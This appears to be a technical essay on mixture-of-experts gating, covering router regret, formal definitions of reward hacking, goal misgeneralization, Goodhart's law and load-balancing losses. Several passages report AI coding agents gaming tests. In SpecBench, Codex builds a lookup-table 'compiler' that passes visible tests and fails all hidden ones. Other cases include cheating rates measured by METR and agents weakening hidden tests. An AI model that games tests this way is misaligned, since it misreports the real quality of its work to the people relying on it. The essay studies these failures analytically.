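### A router that matches the oracle, and an oracle that doesn't help

*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports a router with almost no regret. Kumaresan trained three copies of a 410-million-parameter language model, one each on code, science and fiction, and then trained a router to combine them. The combined model's average loss was within 0.000003 of the loss from sending every text to the specialist for its field.

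This task is easier than routing in a large language model. The specialists had finished training before the router started, and all of them run on every token, so the router gets information about each one. The oracle also picks one specialist per field rather than per token, which makes it easier to match. In a billion-parameter version of the model, the router fell short of the same kind of oracle by 0.059.

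In another of Kumaresan's experiments, the specialists were for Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code. With two of three random seeds, the router sent each language to its own specialist. With the third, it gave the Tamil specialist over 99% of the weight on Yoruba text, and the loss on that text was about 1.7 higher than with the other two. The router's design can't be the reason, because the same kind of router succeeded twice with the same inputs. Hindsight doesn't explain a difference this large between whole bodies of text either. This is a small but unusually clear case of conditional regret that training could have removed.

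A mixture of experts with an oracle router can also have a higher error than a single expert. *More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (Pandey, 2026) trained models to predict an artificial signal that switches between chaos, regular oscillation and noise. A mixture of four experts whose router learned from the true label of each phase had an error of 0.0229, while a model with a single expert had 0.0200. The mixture did much better on the chaotic phase but worse on the other two. This is a small study by one author on synthetic data, and it compares the oracle with a single expert rather than with the same mixture under an ordinary router.

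The result is consistent with the definition of conditional regret. An oracle that picks the component with the lowest expected loss can't do worse than any other way of picking among the same components. But Pandey's "oracle" is given the signal's phase rather than the expert with the lowest loss, and his mixture blends the experts' internal dynamics instead of picking one expert. A gate may therefore have high regret even if it sorts inputs into the categories its designers had in mind, or no regret even if it ignores those categories.

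## What counts as reward hacking, and how to test a gate for it

Regret measures how much performance a gate's choices lose, but not why the gate makes them. One possible explanation is reward hacking, in which training raises a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the real objective) while the real objective gets worse. The two main formal definitions only compare scores, so they can apply to a small network that has no intentions.

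### A compiler that was a lookup table

Coding agents are language models that write, run and revise programs with little supervision. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave such agents 30 programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The agents could see one set, which tested features individually, but not the other, which tested the same features in combination. A program that met the written specification would pass both sets.

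One task was to build a compiler that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that only looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search program that managed the run, chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

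Most of the failures in the study are less clear. One agent built a database with separate code for each kind of query, and the database passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the two scores as reward hacking, although they add that this agent wasn't doing it deliberately. Such a gap may just mean the agent couldn't write the harder program. The lookup table is a better standard of comparison because Codex had already written something that did more of the real task.

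This kind of cheating also occurs outside Codex. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

### Two formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

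$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. It then gets more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but the owner would rather have those two rooms clean. The robot's reward and the owner's are therefore hackable. If the robot also gets 1 for the bedroom, they are unhackable, because its reward leaves out only the kitchen, which is worth no more to the owner than either of the other rooms.

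That result assumes the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean the attic on half the days, chosen at random. This is worth 0.5 a day under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, is worth 0 under the robot's reward and 1 under the owner's, so the pair is hackable again. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can randomise freely, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order or one reward is constant.

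A gate that gives each component a probability can randomise too, so almost any reward other than the shared objective will be hackable with it. Showing that a reward is hackable is therefore a weak finding, because the definition requires only that a harmful change of policy exists, even if training would never make it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this standard for a safe proxy too strict. They also want the definition of hacking to exclude rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy. For example, training on the opposite of the true reward would lower the true reward, but they argue that this isn't hacking because the opposite was never a good proxy.

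Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. A proxy $\tilde{R}$ must have a positive correlation with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(\tilde{R}, R) = r > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

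One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when Laidlaw and colleagues optimised for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited. The true return fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000.

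The same gate can count as reward hacking under one definition and not the other. Suppose training scores the toy gate on how often it picks A, a reasonable proxy because A is better for 80% of the inputs. The gate with the highest score always picks A. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, this score is hackable with the shared objective, because replacing the ideal gate with one that always picks A raises the score from 0.8 to 1 but also raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.28. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether the gate counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy.

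| Base policy | Its loss | Correlation of picking A with low loss | Loss when always picking A | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that tosses a coin | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.28 | No |
| Gate that picks the better component 90% of the time | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.28 | Yes |

### Why an objective can't be hackable with itself

A toy gate trained only on the shared loss could also end up always picking A. It would make the same choices and have the same regret, but neither definition would count this as reward hacking.

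If the shared objective is used as both rewards, they can't form a hackable pair, because that would require two policies for which $J(\pi) < J(\pi')$ and $J(\pi) > J(\pi')$. The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues isn't met either, because although the shared objective is perfectly correlated with itself, a policy that maximises it can't have a lower return than the base policy. A gate that merely does badly on the shared objective is therefore not reward hacking, however large its regret.

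The wording of Laidlaw and colleagues is slightly ambiguous, because someone might describe a gate as "optimised for" the shared objective even if its training failed and it does worse than the base policy on that objective. But they call a proxy hackable only if a policy that actually maximises it falls below the base policy. A gate from a failed run hasn't maximised the proxy, so its poor performance doesn't show that the proxy is hackable.

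The argument also requires the two objectives to be exactly the same, including the inputs they cover. A model can overfit by memorising its training data, which lowers its loss on those data but can raise its loss on new data. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but calling it reward hacking would stretch that term a long way.

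### What the definitions leave open

Both definitions apply to a whole policy, and neither determines which objective should be the standard for one part of a system. Skalse and colleagues' formula is symmetric, so swapping the two rewards doesn't change the result.

Reward hacking by a gate could plausibly be judged against either the shared objective or what the designers want. Under the first standard, a gate can be reward hacking only if training also scores it on something else. Under the second, the shared objective may itself be the proxy. A gate and components that work well together on a flawed objective might then be reward hacking as a whole policy, even though the gate has not diverged from the components.

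Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on which policies are compared. A toy gate that can't tell type 1 from type 2 can only vary how often it picks A, and picking A more often lowers the average loss. For this gate, the frequency of picking A is unhackable with the shared objective, although it is hackable for a gate that can tell the types apart. Letting the components change as well adds policies to compare, which can make an unhackable pair hackable but never the reverse.

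The definitions also assume that the proxy is a reward. They don't settle whether an inaccurate gradient could serve as the proxy instead, and people disagree about how broadly to apply the term "reward hacking".

### Failures that resemble reward hacking

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the training signal is entirely correct. The agent that kept moving to the right after the coin had been moved comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which defines the failure as an agent keeping its capabilities in a new environment but pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning. The model must be capable of achieving the intended goal on the new inputs but behave in a way that achieves a different goal. It doesn't need to represent this different goal internally.

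In one of their experiments, an agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster hits it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no reward. An agent trained only in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained in 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. Both agents had the same reward, so the improvement came from more varied experience during training.

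An agent can also fail through plain incompetence. When Shah and colleagues turned another agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this kind of failure capability misgeneralization. According to the paper, the distinction matters because improving an agent's predictions of what its actions will do may reduce its incompetence but, if it plans with a distorted idea of the reward, make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

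Pseudo-alignment is a narrower idea. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its own objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not on all the data it may meet later. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for red things, and later walk past a blue door to reach a red object that isn't a door. Here the flawed proxy is the model's own objective, whereas in reward hacking it is the score used in training. The paper also distinguishes mesa-optimisers from subsystems, so a gate is not a mesa-optimiser just because it is part of a larger model.

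Goodhart's law covers more than reward hacking. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. The basketball example in the table is from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the other examples are from the 2018 paper.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in it. | A team picks basketball players by height alone. |
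| Extremal | Extreme values of the proxy lie where the usual relationship no longer holds. | Wind speeds exceed what the instruments can measure. |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. | A teacher alters the marks on a test. |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. |

Regressional Goodhart occurs with any inexact measure, but it isn't always harmful. Tall players are probably still better at basketball than average, but by less than their height suggests. The oracle that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested on shuffled answers is an extreme case, because it could select only for luck.

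*On Goodhart's law* examines when selecting on a proxy does real damage, using a simple model where the proxy is the goal plus an error, $M = G + \xi$. If the error has a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. But if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than hugely good outcomes. Among the highest proxy values, a higher value then goes with a worse outcome.

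### Four tests for a gate

The lookup-table compiler had a high score on a proxy, and choosing it made the real result worse. Four questions can establish whether a gate that diverges from the shared objective resembles that case:

1. Is there a signal, distinct from the shared objective, on which training scores the gate?
2. Does the gate do well on that signal?
3. Does more optimisation of the signal make the shared objective worse?
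4. Does the repair lie in changing the objective rather than the optimiser?

For test 1, the signal has to influence training, so a statistic that developers only monitor doesn't count. Following Laidlaw and colleagues, the signal should also be a reasonable proxy, meaning that it correlates with lower shared loss under some sensible reference gate. If no signal meets both conditions, the gate is not reward hacking and the other tests are unnecessary.

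Test 2 excludes gates that do badly on everything. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper about a small coding agent, similarly distinguishes "present" hacks from "effective" ones. An agent that weakens a hidden test has attempted a hack, but the hack is ineffective because the grading software overwrites the file. A gate might not attempt anything in this sense, so its score is what matters.

One way to run test 3 is to give the signal more weight, or train for longer, and measure the shared loss. The result needs a baseline for comparison, because the toy gate that always picks A beats a coin toss but does worse than a gate that is right 90% of the time. An early measurement could also miss the harm, since Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then collapsed. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden scores persisted with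 more search, and in several settings it grew. But a growing gap doesn't establish that the hidden score fell, because the visible score may only have risen faster.

Test 3 alone is not enough, because greater competence can do harm even when the training signal is correct. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose own objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well only because it wrongly believes the dirt it removes ceases to exist. If it learned that the dirt still exists, it would stop cleaning, even though its reward had not changed.

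For test 4, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that studies of reward hacking report whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. With a gate, one could remove the suspect signal, retrain, and see whether the shared loss falls. Another option is to repair the signal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps a flawed reward and adds a correction learned from preferences between pairs of behaviours. On several reward-hacking benchmarks, this required far fewer preferences than learning a new reward, though the preferences were simulated.

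*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not correct such failures in simple grid worlds. It suggests that better exploration, or better methods for working out which actions earned the reward, may not be enough either. In the compiler case, selecting programs by their hidden scores would have been enough for AIDE to choose the genuine compiler, at 43%, over the lookup table, at 0%.

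But a new objective doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. They suggest that richer tests help agents that are able to write the program but lack the signal, and can widen the gap when the program is too hard for them.

A penalty can also reduce reward hacking without correcting the proxy. In the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues kept the average speed as the reward but penalised policies for straying too far from the situations that arise under the base policy. The best version had a true return of about −1,150, twice as good as the base policy and not far from the −930 of a policy trained on the true reward. This penalty could count as a change to the objective or as a restraint on the optimiser, so test 4 does not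 always have a clear answer.

A more reliable version of test 4 is to ask what would happen if a better optimiser trained the gate on exactly the same signal. A gate stuck because of poor optimisation of the shared loss would improve, whereas a reward-hacking gate would raise its proxy further while the shared loss stayed high or got worse.

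## Auxiliary losses that act on the gate

Most designers of mixture-of-experts language models break premise 1 on purpose by adding a loss term that depends on how the router distributes tokens among experts, regardless of how that affects next-token prediction. Of the five sources of divergence, this one comes closest to reward hacking.

### Why routers get extra terms

Without an auxiliary loss to balance the load, routers tend to send more and more tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to get extra tokens early in training also gets extra updates, so it becomes better suited to those tokens and the router sends it more of them. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, trained models with 64 experts per layer and no balancing, and switched the training data to computer code halfway through. By the end, the busiest expert in a layer had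 about seven times an equal share of the tokens, and between 16% and 24% of the experts had almost none.

Uneven use also wastes hardware. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and a layer can't finish until the busiest chip has. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that preventing collapse and evening out the hardware load are different aims. The model may need some experts more than others, but the hardware runs best when all are equally busy.

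### The load-balancing loss

One term usually has to serve both aims. For a layer with $N$ experts, it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of the batch's routing choices that went to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gave expert $i$, computed over all $N$ experts, not just the selected ones. The designers choose $\alpha$, which sets the term's strength. If the router uses all experts equally, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is $1/N$, and the term equals $\alpha$. If it sends everything to one expert with probability 1, the term equals $\alpha N$.

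The share $f_i$ is a count, which stays constant under small changes to the router's scores, so gradient descent treats it as a fixed number. Only $P_i$ carries a gradient. Hou and Yurtsever derive the slope for a single token. With $p_i$ for the router's probabilities on that token and $T$ for the number of tokens in the batch, the slope with respect to expert $i$'s score $s_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{T}\, p_i \Big( \alpha N f_i - \sum_j p_j\, \alpha N f_j \Big).$$

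This has the same form as the slope $p_i(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})$ for the toy gate, with $\alpha N f_i$ in place of the loss $\ell_i$. The balancing term therefore acts on the gate as if it added $\alpha N f_i$ to each expert's loss, with the largest penalty for the most heavily used expert.

Designers often add a second term, the z-loss, to keep the router's scores from growing so large that training becomes unstable. It is the average over tokens of

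$$\Big( \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j} \Big)^2,$$

multiplied by a small weight of its own. The z-loss need not cause any divergence, because adding the same number to every score can bring it to zero without changing which experts the router picks.

Training adds these terms to the prediction loss and uses the total to update the whole model, so it is still true that the gate and the components train on one loss. But the balancing term contains no expert outputs. In a system with a single layer of experts, the total is $L(\Theta, W) + L_{\text{balance}}(\Theta)$, and its gradient with respect to the experts' weights is

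$$\nabla_W \big[ L(\Theta, W) + L_{\text{balance}}(\Theta) \big] = \nabla_W L(\Theta, W).$$

The experts get exactly the updates they would get from the prediction loss, while the router gets different ones.

The separation is less clean in a model with many layers. A router's scores depend on the representation $x$ from earlier layers, so its balancing term sends a gradient into those layers, including their experts. This gradient could train them to produce representations that the router finds easier to spread evenly. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* with a balancing method that changes no other weights in the model.

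### How a balancing term can reverse a ranking

In the toy example, the ideal gate sends 80% of the inputs to A and 20% to B. The auxiliary loss adds 2*α* × 0.8 = 1.6*α* for an input sent to A and 2*α* × 0.2 = 0.4*α* for one sent to B. With the counts held constant, the gate sends a type 1 input to B only if B's loss on it is less than 1.2*α* above A's. At *α* = 0.01 that margin is 0.012, far below the gap of 0.9, so the gate's choices stay the same. If the gap varied from input to input, the auxiliary loss would change the gate's choice only where A's and B's losses were nearly equal.

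At *α* = 1 the margin is 1.2, which is more than the gap. Compare the ideal gate with one that uses A and B equally by also sending three-eighths of the type 1 inputs to B:

| | Task loss | Balancing term at *α* = 1 | Total at *α* = 0.01 | Total at *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal gate | 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.11 | 1.46 |
| Evenly balanced gate | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.37 |

The evenly balanced gate has more than three times the task loss, but at *α* = 1 it has the lower total loss. The ranking reverses at *α* = 0.75.

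Gradient descent would stop short of even use because the surcharge on A shrinks as the gate uses A less. When A's share falls to 72.5%, the two surcharges differ by 2 × (0.725 − 0.275) = 0.9, which just offsets B's disadvantage on type 1 inputs. The gate stops there, with a task loss of 0.17. The total loss is lowest when A's share is about 61% and the task loss is 0.27. Gradient descent does not reach that point because the counts are held constant, so the gradient leaves out the drop in A's count when an input moves to B.

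Routers usually train with a small *α*, such as the 0.01 used for OLMoE. At that value, an expert with twice its fair share of tokens has a penalty 0.02 higher than an unused one, however many experts the layer has. Near-ties between experts are probably common in language models, since Yoon and colleagues found that the choice of experts hardly mattered on nearly four-fifths of tokens. A small *α* may therefore even out much of the load with little harm to performance.

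A halting gate, which decides after each step of computation whether to stop or continue, is often trained with a similar penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the gate should stop whenever another step would lower the loss by less than 0.1. It therefore stops on an input where one more step would cut the loss from 0.30 to 0.22, and the answer is worse than it could have been. Fang and colleagues built such a penalty into their reward by rewarding long correct answers less than short ones, and the deliberation cost that some designers impose on switching options works in much the same way. A halting gate typically reads a state that the components have just computed, so the penalty's gradient can also reach the components and train them to produce states on which the gate stops early.

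### Balancing without a gradient

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed to balance the load without adding anything to the loss. Each expert gets a bias $b_i$, and the router picks the experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens and moves every bias by a fixed step $u$:

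$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the number of tokens expert $i$ received and $\bar{c}$ is the average. The bias affects only which experts run. The weights that combine their outputs still come from the original scores.

They compared this with a balancing loss at *α* = 0.001. They measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Both models did slightly better with the bias, by about 0.006 in terms of loss. The bias also spread the load much more evenly. In the smaller model, the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than its fair share with the balancing loss, but only 4% more with the bias.

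DeepSeek-V3 made the method well known, but later comparisons have had mixed results. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) found a small advantage for the bias in a billion-parameter model. Hou and Yurtsever found hardly any difference. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) found a clear advantage for the balancing loss on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

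| | Measure | Balancing loss | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.56 | 9.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion | Perplexity | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Ahrac and colleagues, 1 billion | Perplexity on web text | 20.54 | 20.40 |
| Hou and Yurtsever, 64 experts, books then code | Perplexity on code | 3.29 | 3.31 |
| Teng and colleagues, 746 million | Average score (higher is better) | 54.0% | 50.8% |
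| Teng and colleagues, 10.3 billion | Average score | 66.3% | 64.3% |

The step size may explain part of the disagreement. For their larger model, Teng and colleagues used a step ten times the size Wang and colleagues chose, but the bias also did worse in their smaller model, which used the original step. In the 2,000 training runs of *Slicing and Dicing*, Li and colleagues saw no clear winner among the balancing settings with up to 128 experts. With more experts, the bias method hurt performance, and they suspect its fixed step was too coarse. *ID Balancing* (2026) also criticises the fixed step, because it does not depend on the size of the imbalance. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of balancing method matters much less than the number and size of the experts.

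Removing the gradient of the balancing loss doesn't consistently help, which suggests that the gradient does no serious damage at the usual settings. But these comparisons can't measure all the harm from balancing, because the bias also changes the router's choices. A balancing loss stops shifting inputs when its penalty no longer outweighs the difference in task loss, whereas the bias method has no such limit. In the toy example, the biases would keep moving until A and B each had half the inputs, at a task loss of about 0.37.

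Hou and Yurtsever tested how the bias affects a trained model. They took models that had used a bias while training on code and set every bias to zero, without changing anything else. Perplexity fell, both on code and on the kind of text the models had trained on before, while the load went most of the way back to the imbalance of a model with no balancing. The experts worked better with the router's unbiased choices even though they had trained under the biased ones, which is good evidence of conditional regret.

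Whether the gate diverged depends on whether it includes the bias. The router's scores stayed fairly close to what suited the experts, but the bias overrode them. Training adjusts the bias, and the bias helps choose the experts, so it is part of the gate by the usual definition. Premise 1 is then false for the bias method as well, because the token counts change part of the gate independently of the loss.

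### More similar router vectors

A balancing loss changes the router's weights, which include one vector for each expert. The router scores each expert by how well the token's representation lines up with that expert's vector. Ahrac and colleagues point out that the prediction loss changes only the vectors of the experts that ran, so each vector comes to reflect the tokens its expert has processed. The balancing loss changes every vector on every token.

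They trained two models from the same starting point, one with a balancing loss and one with biases, and measured the cosine similarity between router vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Average similarity between router vectors | First expert layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss and z-loss | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
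| Bias | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

On average, the vectors were nearly three times more similar with the balancing loss. Ahrac and colleagues attribute this to all the vectors receiving gradients along the same token representations, which could give them a shared component.

That explanation is doubtful, because the model with the balancing loss also had a z-loss. For any one token, the slopes of the balancing loss with respect to the experts' scores add up to zero. The loss pushes some experts' vectors towards the token and others away by the same total amount, so plain gradient descent on it can't change their average. (The optimiser that Ahrac and colleagues used rescales each weight's update, so the cancellation would not be exact.) The z-loss pushes all the vectors in the same direction. With 64 similar scores, it is lowest when each score is about −4.2, and a router without offsets can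 only produce such scores if its vectors share a component. Training a third model with the balancing loss alone would show which term is responsible.

Router vectors can also become more similar without making the choices worse. Adding the same vector to every router vector shifts all of a token's scores equally, so the router picks the same experts with the same weights. The two models' perplexities differed by less than 1%. Ahrac and colleagues also replaced the learned router with a running average of the tokens each expert had processed. That gate received no gradient from any loss, and its perplexity on the training data was only 2.6% higher than with the learned router and biases.

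### Whether balancing pays for itself

An argument for the balancing loss is that it lowers the shared loss in the long run by keeping all the experts trained. It may raise conditional regret a little but lower joint regret by more.

A balancing loss too weak to reverse a collapse can still prevent one, as the toy system with a generalist A (loss 0.25) and an untrained B (loss 1.0) shows. Its gate always picks A, so the surcharges differ by 2*α*, and *α* would have to exceed 0.375 before the gate sent anything to B. At the start of training, however, A and B are about equally bad on almost every input, so even a tiny *α* keeps both in use.

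Hou and Yurtsever's experiments fit this account, but they don't show much benefit from balancing. With *α* = 0.01 from the start, almost no experts fell out of use. Perplexity on code was 3.21 to 3.29, compared with 3.23 to 3.30 for the models without balancing, in which about a fifth of the experts did almost nothing. Hou and Yurtsever trained each unbalanced model only once, so a difference this small could be chance. Code is also a narrow subject, and neglected experts might matter more on varied text.

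Other evidence on balancing losses is also unclear. *Slicing and Dicing* identifies the weakest balancing as the worst setting in its text, but the strongest in a figure caption. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) reports a routed model whose loss was almost the same with a balancing loss (3.087) as without one (3.086). With balancing, the model's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, rose from 10.9 to 14.7. If that gain is real, balancing helped in a way that barely shows in the average loss.

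The reply also fails when the experts are frozen. In *LoRA-Mixer* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), a router can combine small add-on modules that others have already trained. Balancing can't improve those modules. The researchers also object that balancing makes the router use all of them equally, whatever the input is about.

Even when the experts are still learning, an equal share of tokens doesn't ensure that they learn anything useful. Teng and colleagues kept the balancing loss but gave extra weight to the prediction loss of experts that were doing badly, which raised the larger model's average score from 66.3% to 67.7%. In *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026), Hu, Cao and colleagues note that balancing doesn't stop several experts from learning the same thing. One of their added losses penalises two experts for responding similarly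 to the same token. Unlike a balancing loss, it acts directly on the experts' weights, and it lowered perplexity in their tests.

### Applying the four tests

The balancing term influences training and is distinct from the shared objective, but it is a reasonable proxy, as test 1 requires, only when the reference gate has already begun to neglect a useful component. Take a toy gate that overuses A, sending it every type 1 input and half of the type 2 inputs. Its loss is 0.19, and picking the less-used component, B, has a correlation of 0.11 with low loss. For the gate that picks the better component 90% of the time, the same correlation is −0.41.

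The evenly balanced gate meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking if the first of those gates is the base policy, because its loss is 0.37 and the base policy's is 0.19. The definition fits only approximately, since they assume a reward for each choice and the balancing term is computed over a whole batch.

The best evidence for tests 2 and 3 comes from an experiment in which Hou and Yurtsever continued training OLMoE on code with different values of *α*. MMLU is a collection of exam questions on many subjects.

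| *α* | Excess load on the busiest expert | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier data | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 583% | 2.19 | 7.23 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 443% | 2.19 | 7.21 | 49% |
| 0.08 | 230% | 2.22 | 7.32 | 46% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 2.25 | 7.60 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 2.27 | 7.77 | 42% |
| 4 | 23% | 2.29 | 8.38 | 41% |

At the usual *α* of 0.01, the router does badly on the balancing signal and the term does no visible harm, so tests 2 and 3 both fail. Both tests succeed only at values well above those developers normally use, where the router does well on the signal and each increase in *α* worsens both perplexities.

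Test 4 checks whether the fix is to change the objective, and in the toy example it is. At *α* = 1, ordinary gradient descent stops at a task loss of 0.17, while an optimiser that found the true minimum of the total loss would end at a higher task loss, 0.27. Lowering *α* reduces the task loss.

A strong balancing term therefore behaves much like a hacked proxy. The main difference from the lookup-table compiler is that the designers wrote down the second objective and chose its weight. By setting *α* = 1, they accepted up to 1 unit of extra task loss for each unit by which the balancing term falls. The evenly balanced gate adds 0.27 to the task loss and takes 0.36 off the balancing term, so the total loss falls. The gate is doing what the designers want if they value using the hardware evenly that much, but if they wanted balance only as a way to train better experts, they set *α* too high.

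However, the declared trade-off covers only what the formula measures, and the formula is an imperfect measure of even use. Suppose a router with two experts picks A for 60% of inputs, each time with a probability of 0.51, and B for the other 40% with a probability of 0.99. The average probabilities are then 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B, and at *α* = 1 the term is 2 × (0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.69) = 0.92. That is lower than the 1.00 for perfectly even use, even though A handles 50% more inputs than B. A router that lowered the term this way would be closer to the compiler, because its designers accepted the trade-off to get an even load and would not be getting one.

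## Gradient estimates that misreport the shared loss

A gate can diverge from the shared objective even if designers add nothing to the loss. Premise 2, that every change to the gate follows the gradient of the shared loss, is false when the substitute gradient for a hard choice points the wrong way.

### Why a hard choice has no ordinary gradient

Suppose the toy gate gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, and runs only the component with the higher score. If B's score rises to 1.1, A still runs and the loss stays the same, so the slope is zero. When B's score passes 2, the loss jumps to the loss B produces, and the slope is undefined at the jump.

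One common remedy is to multiply the chosen component's output by its gate probability, so that the scores affect the size of the output. Another is to have the gate pick a component at random according to its probabilities. The expected loss then changes smoothly with the scores, because a small change in a score slightly changes how often each component runs. But computing the exact gradient of the expected loss requires the loss of every component on every input, and sparse models are designed to avoid running every component.

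### The part of the gradient that training drops

Liu, Gao and Chen (2023), in *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training*, analyse a router that uses both remedies. It runs expert $i$ with probability $p_i$ and multiplies the expert's output $E_i(x)$ by $p_i$. With $\ell$ for the loss as a function of the layer's output, the expected loss is $\sum_i p_i\, \ell(p_i E_i(x))$. Each $p_i$ appears twice, so the gradient has two parts:

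$$\nabla_\Theta L = \underbrace{\sum_i \ell\big(p_i E_i(x)\big)\, \nabla_\Theta p_i}_{\text{how often each expert runs}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\, \nabla_\Theta\, \ell\big(p_i E_i(x)\big)}_{\text{how much weight its output gets}}$$

The gate's gradient has two parts. The first comes from how heavily the gate weights an expert's output, and back-propagation can estimate it from the one expert that ran. The second comes from how often the gate chooses each expert. It depends on how the experts' losses differ, and conventional training sets it to zero.

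A small example shows how this can train a gate toward the worse choice. The correct output is 1. A outputs 0.5, and B would output 1.0. The gate gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. When A runs, the layer's output is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the squared loss is 0.49. The slope of that loss with respect to A's weight is −2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.7, so the update increases A's weight. This lowers the loss when A runs, because the layer's output was too small. But B would have had a loss of 0.36 at its current weight and zero at full weight.

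A gate that always runs its highest-scoring component would repeat this update until A had all the weight, at a loss of 0.25. A gate that samples would sometimes run B. When B runs, the layer's output is 1 − *p*, where *p* is A's probability. The loss is then *p*², and its slope of 1.2 pushes the gate towards B.

| Sampling gate, A's probability 0.6 | Slope with respect to A's probability |
|---|---|
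| Part that conventional training drops | 0.49 − 0.36 = +0.13 |
| Part that back-propagation estimates | 0.6 × (−0.7) + 0.4 × 1.2 = +0.06 |
| True slope of the expected loss | +0.19 |

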